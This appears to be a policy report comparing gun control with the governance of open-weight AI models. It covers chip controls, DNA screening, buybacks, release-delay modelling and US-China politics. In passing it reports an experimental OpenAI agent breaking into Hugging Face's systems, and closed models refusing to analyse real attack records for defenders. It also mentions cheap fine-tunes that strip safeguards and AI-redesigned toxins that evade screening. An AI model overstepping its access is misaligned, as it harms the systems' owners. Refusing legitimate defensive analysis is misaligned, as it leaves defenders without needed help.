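California's experience is a warning about screening buyers of chips or DNA, because a database with out-of-date addresses can block tens of thousands of legitimate customers. The check works better in a market small enough for the seller to phone a customer and sort out the problem.

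### How much hardware a model needs

The memory a model needs grows with its number of weights, so the largest Chinese release of the first seven months of 2026 needs about 350 times as much as a model with 8 billion weights. Compressing each weight from one byte to half a byte halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning every weight takes much more memory, about 16 bytes per weight with a common method, because the software must also store how each weight is changing.

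| Task | Model with 8 billion weights | Model with 2.78 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Run at one byte per weight | 8 GB | 2,780 GB |
| Run at half a byte per weight | 4 GB | 1,390 GB |
| Fine-tune every weight | 128 GB | 44,480 GB |

These figures leave out the extra memory a model uses while running. A good laptop can run the small model. The large one needs at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run, even after compression, and 556 to fine-tune every weight. But methods such as LoRA, which train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, need little more memory than running the model.

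Buying 18 such chips at $30,000 each would cost roughly half a million dollars, while renting them at $4 an hour each would cost $72 an hour. Chips are therefore a serious obstacle for someone who wants to own them, but a much smaller one for someone who can rent them without attracting attention, which is why proposals to identify cloud customers matter.

### Rules built into chips

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that governments should spend less effort on restricting model files and more on the hardware that runs them. Its main example is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to give each AI chip a tamper-resistant enclosure and a second processor that checks whether the chip's use follows agreed rules. The processor could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the data or the model.

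The paper proposes three rules to start with:

- Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set amount of compute.
- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips would confirm at regular intervals that they still follow the rules, and those that failed to do so would lose some of their capabilities.

A chip wouldn't need a constant internet connection, because it could check a licence offline and renew it periodically.

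The first rule would help regulators find new developers of large models, but like the EU's threshold for modified models, it would not cover the cheap alterations that remove safeguards. Even a threshold at a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 would be over 4,000 times the compute used for the two-dollar fine-tune described earlier.

The second rule conflicts with open release. If the most capable models could run only on approved machines, their developers could hardly publish the weights in the usual way. The paper otherwise defends open weights, so it needs to explain how a public download would fit this rule.

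Even a well-designed chip couldn't easily recognise a dangerous model. Detection software can look for the shape of a pistol switch, but a model whose safeguards have been removed is a list of numbers much like the original. Manufacturers could limit chips to running models with an approved signature, but that would block every private fine-tune, including the furniture shop's.

Old chips are another gap. The paper acknowledges that they would keep working for years without the new controls, though their share of all computing power would shrink. It compares this with the end of leaded petrol, when governments allowed a transition but set stricter standards for new products. The comparison works for training leading models, which requires large numbers of new chips, but less well for misuse, because an attacker can run an existing model on a few old chips.

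Chip smuggling is a smaller problem for the overall balance of computing power than for misuse. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which is modest by a leading developer's standards but enough to run nearly 300 compressed copies of the largest open-weight model.

The supply chain is still unusually easy to regulate. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, so a rule that bound both companies would reach most new hardware. Their customers may object. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features and argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers a target. Strict controls would give China another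 reason to use its own chips.

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of capability also keeps falling. The paper cites Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 dropped more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Controls on chips can delay the spread of a new capability, perhaps by a few years, but probably can't keep it from small users permanently.

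### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA usually sends the sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Someone who used an AI model to plan a biological weapon might need to place such an order, which would give the company a chance to stop them.

Careful companies check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with ordinary relatives. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether they have a legitimate reason to order a dangerous sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to do both checks, says they account for about 80 percent of the market.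 But screening is voluntary, so a customer who fears the checks can go to a seller outside the group.

US rules have worked mainly through research funding. A 2024 White House framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen their orders. It also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. From October 2026, screening was to cover sequences as short as 50 letters, down from 200. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers that screen, but neither policy was a law that bound every seller.

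A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, would do the same in the EU. Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024.

Tests show that screening often fails. In 2006 a Guardian journalist got a company to send a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a home address. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless on their own, and turning such material into a working virus takes considerable skill, but most suppliers' checks could not stop a knowledgeable customer.

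AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, then ran the sequences through the screening programs that DNA companies use. They didn't make any of the proteins. The programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

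That update is encouraging because suppliers could install it before anyone exploited the weakness, whereas nobody can fix every copy of a published model. New screening software also protects against people using old models, as long as all suppliers adopt it.

DNA screening would not stop every biological attack, because some pathogens and toxins occur in nature. Benchtop synthesisers could also weaken screening by letting users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. They raise the same problem as 3D printers, but laboratories have far fewer of them, and regulators could still require screening before the machines become common.

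### Which supplies are worth controlling

| Item | Who supplies it | What a sale tells the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3D printers | Many makers, some using open designs | Nothing about later print jobs |
| Ammunition | Thousands of shops | Who the buyer is, but not their plans |
| Advanced AI chips | A few designers, and mainly one manufacturer | How much computing power the buyer gets, but not which models they will run |
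| Made-to-order DNA | Dozens of companies | The exact sequence the customer wants |

Advanced chips are the scarcest of these items and come from the fewest companies. Tracking them is therefore a good way to monitor the training of new leading models, but it would do little to stop misuse of existing ones. DNA has more suppliers, but each order contains evidence of its purpose, and few people outside biology need to place one. Legally requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders would therefore burden far fewer people than checking every ammunition buyer or every print job. It would also protect against attackers who used a closed model or no AI at all. Governments could introduce this requirement without settling the argument over open weights.

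Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An attacker needs a capable model, a computer and a target with a flaw, and the flaws don't come from a few companies that could check each order. Hardware is the only physical supply governments could control, and an attacker may need little of it, since one open-weight model's attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost little more than a dollar. To limit cyber misuse, governments have to rely more on testing models before release and on fixing software before attackers reach it.

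## Guns already owned, and supply from elsewhere

Rules on sales and releases don't cover what people already have or what arrives from places with weaker rules. If gun sales in the United States stopped tomorrow, about nine in ten of today's guns would probably still exist in ten years. Australia and New Zealand got rid of certain guns faster by banning them and paying owners for them. A government can't recall an open-weight model in the same way, because one surviving copy can replace all the others. A government may be able to delay a release, but that helps only if defenders use the time better than attackers do.

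### How slowly the stock changes

No one counts the guns that leave circulation each year. When Philip Cook, a public policy researcher at Duke University, tried to estimate the number of American guns in the early 1990s, he assumed that 1 percent left circulation each year. He told The Trace (2023) that this was a "what if" figure, since the true rate is above zero but unlikely to be as high as 5 percent. At Cook's rate, about 352 million of the roughly 465 million guns that have entered the US market since 1899 would still be in circulation.

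If a stock of 400 million guns shrank by 1 percent a year, with no new sales, 362 million (90 percent) would remain after ten years, and half would remain after 69 years. Even if it shrank by 5 percent a year, 60 percent would remain after ten years.

If a new law covered every gun sold from now on, and Americans kept buying 15 million a year, after ten years they would own about 143 million guns bought under the law, out of a total of 505 million. Even if everyone obeyed it, the law would cover 28 percent of all guns Americans owned.

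Crime could respond faster than that, because new guns make up a larger share of the guns police trace than of all guns owned. A law that kept new guns from criminals would cut off much of their supply within a few years, unless criminals switched to the hundreds of millions of older guns.

### Buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, license every owner and register every gun. Owners of the banned guns had about a year to sell them to the government. They sold roughly 640,000, about a fifth of all the guns in the country, for about A$300 million. Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was, because some states had never registered rifles and shotguns.

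In 2010, the economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared Australian states and found that gun suicides had fallen most where people handed in the most guns per head. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 percent. They also estimated a fall in gun homicides, but with much less certainty. An 80 percent reduction seems too large for a programme that removed a fifth of the guns, and the new licensing and storage rules may explain part of it.

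In 2016 Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones found that gun deaths had fallen by about 3 percent a year before the reforms and 5 percent a year afterwards. But suicides and homicides by other means, which had been rising, also began to fall, so the researchers couldn't attribute the faster decline to the gun laws.

Australia had 13 mass shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before the reforms and then none until 2018, when a man killed six of his relatives. New Zealand, which has about a fifth as many people, still allowed guns similar to those Australia had banned, and it also had no shooting on that scale between 1997 and 2019.

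In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within a month, and by the December deadline owners had handed in about 56,000 in exchange for roughly NZ$100 million. Estimates of how many banned guns existed ranged from 56,000 to 173,000, so owners handed in somewhere between a third and nearly all of them. The country had no general register of guns at the time and didn't start one until 2023. It also has so few gun homicides in a normal year that researchers will struggle to detect any effect of the ban.

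### Canada's slow start

Canada banned about 1,500 models of "assault-style" gun in May 2020 and later extended the list to more than 2,500. But it didn't open a national programme to buy them from individual owners until January 2026. In a trial in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, the previous autumn, the government expected to collect about 200 guns and got 25. It had budgeted to buy about 136,000 guns nationwide. Alberta and Saskatchewan opposed the programme, and several police forces declined to help collect the guns.

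Meanwhile, for more than five years, owners had kept guns they could neither use nor sell. The restrictions may still have prevented some harm, since law-abiding owners could no longer take the guns out or pass them on, but thieves could still steal them.

### Australia after the Bondi Beach attack

In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. By then Australians owned over 4 million guns, more than before Port Arthur, because they had since bought more guns than the government bought back.

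Australia's parliament passed laws in January for a second national buyback and tighter licence checks, according to Dunya News' *Australia gun buyback to start in November, PM Albanese says* (2026). The state of New South Wales has introduced a limit of four guns per owner, with a higher limit for groups such as farmers. Since 2 November it has paid up to A$1,000 for each eligible gun above the limit, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026).

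Australia's federal government wanted every state to agree to the national gun buyback by 31 March, according to NRA-ILA's *Australia’s National Gun Buyback Already an “Extinct Policy”* (2026). In late October, New South Wales was still the only state that had joined, although gun owners there could hand in hundreds of thousands of guns (The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026)).

Unlike the 1996 ban on types of gun, a limit on numbers restricts how many guns each person can own. Two attackers need only a few guns, so a limit of four probably wouldn't have stopped the Bondi attack. The limit would reduce the number of guns a thief could steal from one house. The tighter licence checks address the attack more directly.

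### What the large buybacks had in common

Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 both made it illegal to keep the guns, offered reasonable compensation and set a deadline within about a year. They also stopped owners from buying replacements, which is easier for an island country with few gun makers. Both schemes had broad political support, which Canada's scheme and Australia's second one have lacked.

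American buybacks have almost none of these features. They are usually local and voluntary, and an owner can hand in a broken revolver and spend the money on a new pistol. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, calls the evidence for them limited and mixed at best, but notes that buybacks collect so few guns that studies could miss a real effect. *Have US gun buyback programs misfired?* (2025) found no evidence that they reduce gun crime.

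If a city with 100,000 guns collects 500, it removes 0.5 percent of them, which is less than it would lose in a normal year at Cook's rate. To match Australia's first buyback, the United States would have to collect a fifth of its guns, or 80 million, which would cost $40 billion at $500 each.

### Guns that come from weaker-law states

Guns also come into places with strict laws from elsewhere. In 2001 Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and Lisa Hepburn used traces to study where criminals in 25 US cities got their guns. In-state dealers had sold 34 percent of the traced guns in states that both licensed buyers and registered guns, compared with 84 percent in states that did neither. New York's attorney general later found that 74 percent of the guns police recovered in the state between 2010 and 2015 came from other states, as did 86 percent of the handguns.

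These shares don't show that strict laws fail. If a law halves the number of local guns that reach criminals and nothing else changes, the out-of-state share rises even though criminals get fewer guns. The economist Brian Knight found in a 2013 study of gun flows that guns tend to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, mostly between nearby states. Criminals were also more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws. Distance still protects a strict state to some extent, because a trafficker has to buy the guns, drive them across the border and risk arrest on the way.

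### Mexico after the US assault-weapon ban

The best evidence that weaker laws in one place can increase killings in another comes from Mexico. When the US ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, dealers in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico could sell the guns again. California had its own ban, so little changed there. In a 2013 study, Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce compared Mexican municipalities near the crossings into Texas, Arizona and New Mexico with those near California, before and after the US ban expired.

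Homicides, gun homicides and gun seizures rose more near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. The researchers estimated that the change caused about 240 additional deaths a year in the border area in 2005 and 2006. The increase was largest in drug-trafficking areas where local elections had become more competitive. The researchers suggested that political competition had broken up informal deals between cartels and local officials, giving cartels more reason to fight.

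This design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, because anything that affected the whole border would cancel out. But in those years cartels were also fighting over Nuevo Laredo, across the river from Texas. Although the researchers controlled for drug trafficking, no statistical control can fully separate the effect of a cartel war from the effect of the gun supply it draws on.

The ban had little measurable effect inside the United States, where other guns were easy to buy, but its end seems to have mattered in Mexico. Legal guns are very hard to get there, and cartels especially want military-style rifles. A change in foreign supply probably matters most where local supply is small and somebody is ready to use the weapons.

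### Why a model can't be bought back

Suppose 1,000 people have copies of an open-weight model, and a government tries to persuade or force them to delete it. Each copy has a 99 percent chance of being deleted, independently of the others. On average, ten copies would remain, and the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of removing every copy would require a 99.93 percent chance of deleting each one, and popular models have far more than 1,000 copies.

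A gun buyback with 99 percent compliance would be very successful, because the remaining 1 percent of owners could not supply everyone else. But if 99 percent of people deleted their copies of an open-weight model, anyone who kept one could post it again for everyone to download. Paying people to delete their copies would not solve this, because they can't prove that they kept no backup, and it would make the problem worse by encouraging others to download the model to collect the payment.

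Supply from other countries is also harder to stop for models than for guns. In June 2026, the day after the US government restricted two closed Anthropic models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available everywhere. A day later, the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare describes these announcements as responses to the American decision, but only their timing and marketing could have been, since training a leading model takes longer than a day or two. Still, customers who lost access to a restricted model could download an alternative within a day, whereas a gun has to be physically carried across the border.

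### What a delay can buy

The comparison with guns is too gloomy in one respect, because most people who use AI for work move to better models as they appear. A rule on new releases could therefore cover most ordinary use within a few years. Attackers can keep an old model, so delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that model can find. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the clearinghouse has started to receive and rank reports but has published nothing on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

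Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against an early ban because, if closed models reveal a danger about six months before open-weight models reach it, people will have time to prepare. According to the essay, governments will probably ignore warnings but act quickly after a first serious attack. That attack would probably be limited, because AI should make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective.

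A ban after the first attack would stop only later releases, because the model the attacker used would already be widely available. The argument therefore works only if the first attack comes from a model much weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which are common enough to give an early warning. Attempts at biological attacks are rare, and the essay acknowledges that models might improve greatly between one attempt and the next. It argues that a wave of hacking would alarm governments in time, but this depends on governments treating a cyberattack as a warning about biology.

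### Who does withholding delay?

Daniel Commey's model asks who is actually delayed when a developer withholds an AI model with both helpful and harmful uses. It compares four policies:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and provides the model through a service.
- Defenders first: selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded release: the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
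- Minimally restricted release: the developer publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

The people who might use the model fall into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, build one or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and networks.

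If a developer withholds the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long the group has already waited. The probability of having a substitute after *t* years is then 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the group's rate of success and 1/λ is its average wait. In the main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. Immediate release gives everyone access at once:

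| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year if the developer withholds the model | Increase from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | 0% | 100 points |

Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But the effect in the last row may outweigh this, since release gives opportunistic attackers something they could not otherwise get. To compare the policies, Commey subtracts the expected harm from the benefits of access, discounting later years, and then subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing weights that nobody can take back.

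The defenders-first policy works only if defenders install protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need five months on average, and attackers find substitutes at the rate above, a six-month head start succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A one-month head start succeeds 18 percent of the time, and even an unlimited one fails in more than a quarter of cases. A head start of a few weeks therefore helps little unless defenders can repair their systems within days.

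In the main example, the defenders-first policy does best, slightly ahead of safeguarded release. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much opportunistic misuse there is. Safeguarded release was best in 44 percent of them, defenders-first in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimally restricted release in 7 percent. The inputs are illustrative guesses, so these percentages are not probabilities. With a wider range of inputs, safeguarded release was best in 33 percent of cases and controlled access in 32 percent.

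The model has other limits:

- A substitute is either good enough or useless, with nothing in between.
- The groups find substitutes independently, so no single leak or foreign release supplies them all at once.
- The cost of a catastrophe is something the user must put in, and the model can't estimate it.

Commey also assumes in the main example that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. That looks optimistic, because anyone can download versions with the safeguards already removed. A lower figure would strengthen the case for a defenders-first policy or controlled access.

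The model is still useful because it shows what a developer would have to measure before claiming that delay helps. The calculation should include the benefits to defenders, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows. After an experimental OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's security team turned to GLM-5.2 only after closed models refused to analyse the records, which contained real attack commands. Commey cautions that one incident can't show how often such refusals occur.

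### The US debate over Chinese models

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 came close to the best American models on some benchmarks at a much lower price. Moonshot denied the accusation that it had trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect.

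Officials then floated several responses, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. They included using emergency economic powers to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government computers, issuing warnings from financial regulators, requiring disclosure, and imposing export controls. Export controls are an odd tool here because Americans import the models. Companies objected quickly. An essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a letter of 22 July from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. Nearly half of the founders who replied to a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models to power their products.

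Dario Amodei said that a ban would not stop attackers and acknowledged that it would protect Anthropic from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that he preferred tighter controls on chips and action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale. Anthropic added that the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret for the Chinese military, which a ban on downloads wouldn't affect.

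Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, were still asking in November what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council essay raises some of the hard cases, such as a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The likely reach of a US ban varies a great deal:

| Where someone uses the Chinese model | What a US ban could do |
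|---|---|
| Government computers | Stop nearly all use, since agencies control their own software |
| US hosts and cloud companies | Stop open sales of access, but not a customer who secretly runs the model on a rented machine |
| A US company's own servers | Deter most companies through fines, audits and the risk of exposure |
| An American derivative | Depends on how the ban defines a Chinese model |
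| A private computer | Very little |
| A host in another country | Nothing directly |

Derivatives are the worst problem. If the ban excluded them, anyone could avoid it with a fine-tune costing a few dollars, but including them would extend the ban to the many large American models adapted from Chinese ones.

A ban would thus mainly affect the users least likely to cause harm. A better reason for a ban is to protect those users from flaws that a foreign developer may have hidden in a model. That reason supports keeping Chinese models out of power stations and defence systems, but not out of every startup.

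The Just Security essay proposes admitting any model to the US market if it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. China could hardly object in principle, since it requires its own review before a company offers a model to the public there. The proposal would also let regulators withdraw a model if they later found a flaw. Withdrawing an open-weight model would end legitimate sales but leave every downloaded copy in place, so testing before release matters far more than testing afterward.

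### Beijing's draft export controls

Beijing may restrict the supply. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China's commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, and the options went as far as barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw Beijing moving towards three tiers. Developers could publish basic models freely, the government would review leading ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

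On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

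Chinese developers can still release open-weight models. The draft does not cover technology that is already public or access through a website or app, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation was still open. But the draft would let Beijing hold back a particular model, whether for safety or to keep a commercial advantage.

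If China did stop releasing its best models openly, the usual objection to American rules would weaken, because US developers could no longer say that an equally capable Chinese model would appear anyway. But some developers might see an opportunity to take over the market, and a US government worried about China's lead in open models would be tempted to encourage them.

### Could the two countries agree?

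Guns offer a discouraging precedent for international agreement. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in 2013, requires members to consider how a buyer might misuse weapons before they approve an export. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying. Each member judges its own exports, and no inspectors check those decisions.

An agreement on open-weight models would have some advantages over that treaty. Most of the important developers are in two countries, and both governments have reasons to fear misuse. China's commerce ministry said its draft controls were partly meant to prevent misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. A promise not to publish a certain kind of model would also be unusually easy to check, since publication is visible to everyone. But by the time one side noticed a violation,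 the weights would already be public.

The US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But as President Xi arrived in Washington for a summit that month, Hedlin wrote that US policy on open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. Just Security suggests a neutral technical agency whose tests both governments would accept. The agency would take years to build, and each government would worry about showing its best models to the other.

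A narrower agreement is more realistic. Each government could require its own developers to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons before publishing its weights, and the governments could share their test methods without sharing the models. Neither country gains from letting strangers make a pathogen that could infect its own people, so this agreement would require less trust than one on cyber capabilities, which both countries use for spying. It would work only until a developer in a third country could publish an equally dangerous model, so the two governments would need to bring in other countries before then.

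## Duties of owners and makers after the sale

A government that can't take a product back can still set rules for its owner and make the manufacturer pay for some of the harm the product causes. Some of the strongest US evidence on gun laws concerns how people store and use the guns they own, rather than who buys them. Governments could place similar duties on businesses that run open-weight models, but private users are much harder to reach because nobody knows who has a copy. Since 2005 a federal law has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. AI developers have no such shield, though the law is still unsettled on what a developer owes to someone harmed with a model it released.

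### Storing guns where children live

According to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), only three of 18 types of gun policy had any "supportive" evidence, the highest grade, and all three affect how owners store, carry or use guns. Two of them make violence worse: stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat, and laws that require officials to give a carry permit to anyone who meets fixed conditions. The third type, child-access-prevention laws, reduces deaths. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition also gives the top grade to one rule about buyers, finding that higher minimum ages for buying a gun reduce gun suicides among young people.

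A child-access-prevention law makes gun owners legally responsible if they leave a gun where a child can get it. By January 2025, 35 states and Washington, DC, had one. Some of these laws apply only after a child gets the gun, while the strictest make careless storage a crime even if no child touches it. RAND's 2026 edition rates the evidence as "supportive" that these laws reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among children and adolescents. The effect is clearest for laws that punish careless storage itself.

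The size of the effect is much less certain. In the studies RAND had reviewed by 2024, the estimated reduction ranged from 10 to 76 percent. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, suspect that even estimates near the bottom of that range are too high. They re-examined a study that found that states with these laws had 13 percent fewer gun suicides among adolescents, but also 9 percent fewer adolescent suicides by other means and 6 percent fewer gun suicides among adults. A rule about locking guns away from children should barely affect the last two, so something else about those states was probably reducing suicide.

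The law appears to reduce adolescent gun suicides by 13 percent and other adolescent suicides by 8.7 percent. If the second reduction is entirely due to other causes, the law's own effect is 0.87 ÷ 0.913 = 0.95, a reduction of about 5 percent. Correcting with adult gun suicides instead gives a reduction of 8 percent. Both estimates are also compatible with no effect. The adult correction would remove too much if safer storage protects some adults, but MacAllister and colleagues point out that most adults who die by gun suicide own the gun and can unlock it.

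RAND's top grade is compatible with a small effect, but several studies can agree because they share a bias. The correction also covers only suicide, so it doesn't change the evidence on accidents and homicides.

One reason for a small effect is that many owners haven't heard of the law. About half don't know whether their state has one, and owners in states with such a law are no more likely to lock up their guns than owners elsewhere. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) also describes the laws' influence on storage as unclear. Locking up guns doesn't always keep adolescents from getting them, either. In one survey, nearly a quarter of adolescents in homes where every gun was locked up said they could get a loaded one within five minutes.

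### Securing what a model can reach

It makes sense for owners of an open-weight model to secure the computer that runs it and the data and tools connected to it. Locking away the model file achieves nothing when anyone can download another copy.

Many people who run open-weight models leave their computers open to anyone on the internet. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such machines running Ollama, a popular program for these models. A stranger who finds one can use the model at the owner's expense, and any resulting attack appears to come from the owner's internet address.

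A model connected to other software can do more damage. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes an AI agent that proposes deleting an article. The publishing system determines whether the agent may delete it, whether anyone can restore it and whether there is a record. The essay therefore argues that the business that sets those permissions should be responsible for them, while the developer is responsible for testing and release.

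A duty of secure configuration could require a business to password-protect its model server, keep logs, limit the model's tools and have a person approve irreversible actions. Businesses already have similar duties to protect customers' personal data, and they have addresses, auditors and insurers. Hobbyists running models at home have none of these. If half of gun owners don't know about a storage law that may be decades old, very few hobbyists would know about a similar rule for models.

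Like a gun safe, secure configuration protects against accidents and misuse by outsiders, but not against an owner who wants to do harm.

### Orders to remove guns from a dangerous person

An extreme risk protection order, often called a "red flag" order, deals with a dangerous owner. By mid-2026, 22 states and Washington, DC, had a law providing for them. The procedure usually has these steps:

1. A police officer, or in many states a relative or household member, asks a court for an order and describes what the person has said or done.
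2. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the person, who must give up any guns and can't buy more.
3. The court holds a hearing at which the person can respond.
4. If the judge still finds the person dangerous, a longer order begins. It expires unless the court renews it.

*Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence* (Rochford and Ashok, 2026) compares the rules in ten states. Temporary orders last between one week and 30 days. Longer ones usually last up to a year, but the limit is six months in Vermont and five years in California. Most of the ten require "clear and convincing" evidence for the longer order and accept weaker evidence for the temporary one.

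Critics object that a person can lose a constitutional right before getting a chance to be heard. Temporary orders expire quickly, which limits that harm but doesn't remove it. In 2024 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a federal ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. The ruling suggests that courts will accept disarming someone a judge has found dangerous, but the people in that case had already received notice and a chance to be heard.

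### What removal orders prevent

RAND rates the evidence that these orders reduce suicides as "limited". The most encouraging studies follow the people placed under them. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* estimates that preventing one suicide takes 17 to 23 orders, or 13 to 18 where the court papers mentioned a risk of suicide. The researchers counted suicides among people under orders, used those deaths to estimate the number of attempts, and then estimated how many more people would have died if they had still had their guns. The result depends heavily on an assumption about how often a gun owner who attempts suicide would use a gun.

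Studies of whole populations are less consistent, as *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders* notes. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared counties in four states that passed these laws between 2018 and 2020 with counties in eight states that passed no gun laws. It estimated that the laws prevented 675 gun suicides, or 3.79 per 100,000 people. That figure is hard to believe, because gun suicides in the four states averaged only 2.1 per 100,000 over the study period. The rate would have had to nearly triple without the laws. The effect also appeared only in the year after a law passed.

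Brown and colleagues found no measurable switch to other methods of suicide in that year. Some people may still have switched, because the margin of error runs from 6.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 1.9 more. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners*, a working paper on California, estimates 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners. That result is more plausible, though its margin of error includes zero.

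The evidence on violence against other people is weaker. UC Davis Health's *Data suggests ‘red flag’ laws are linked to sustained reductions in arrests* (2026) reports on 679 Californians who received orders from 2016 to 2019. Their arrests for violent crime were 71 percent lower during the order than in the six months before it, and 75 percent lower in the six months after it ended.

Those figures compare the same people's arrests before and after an order. Courts issue an order because someone has just made threats or committed an offence, so arrests would probably have fallen anyway. Some people may also have been in jail, where they were unlikely to be arrested again. A comparison with similar people who received no order would be much more convincing.

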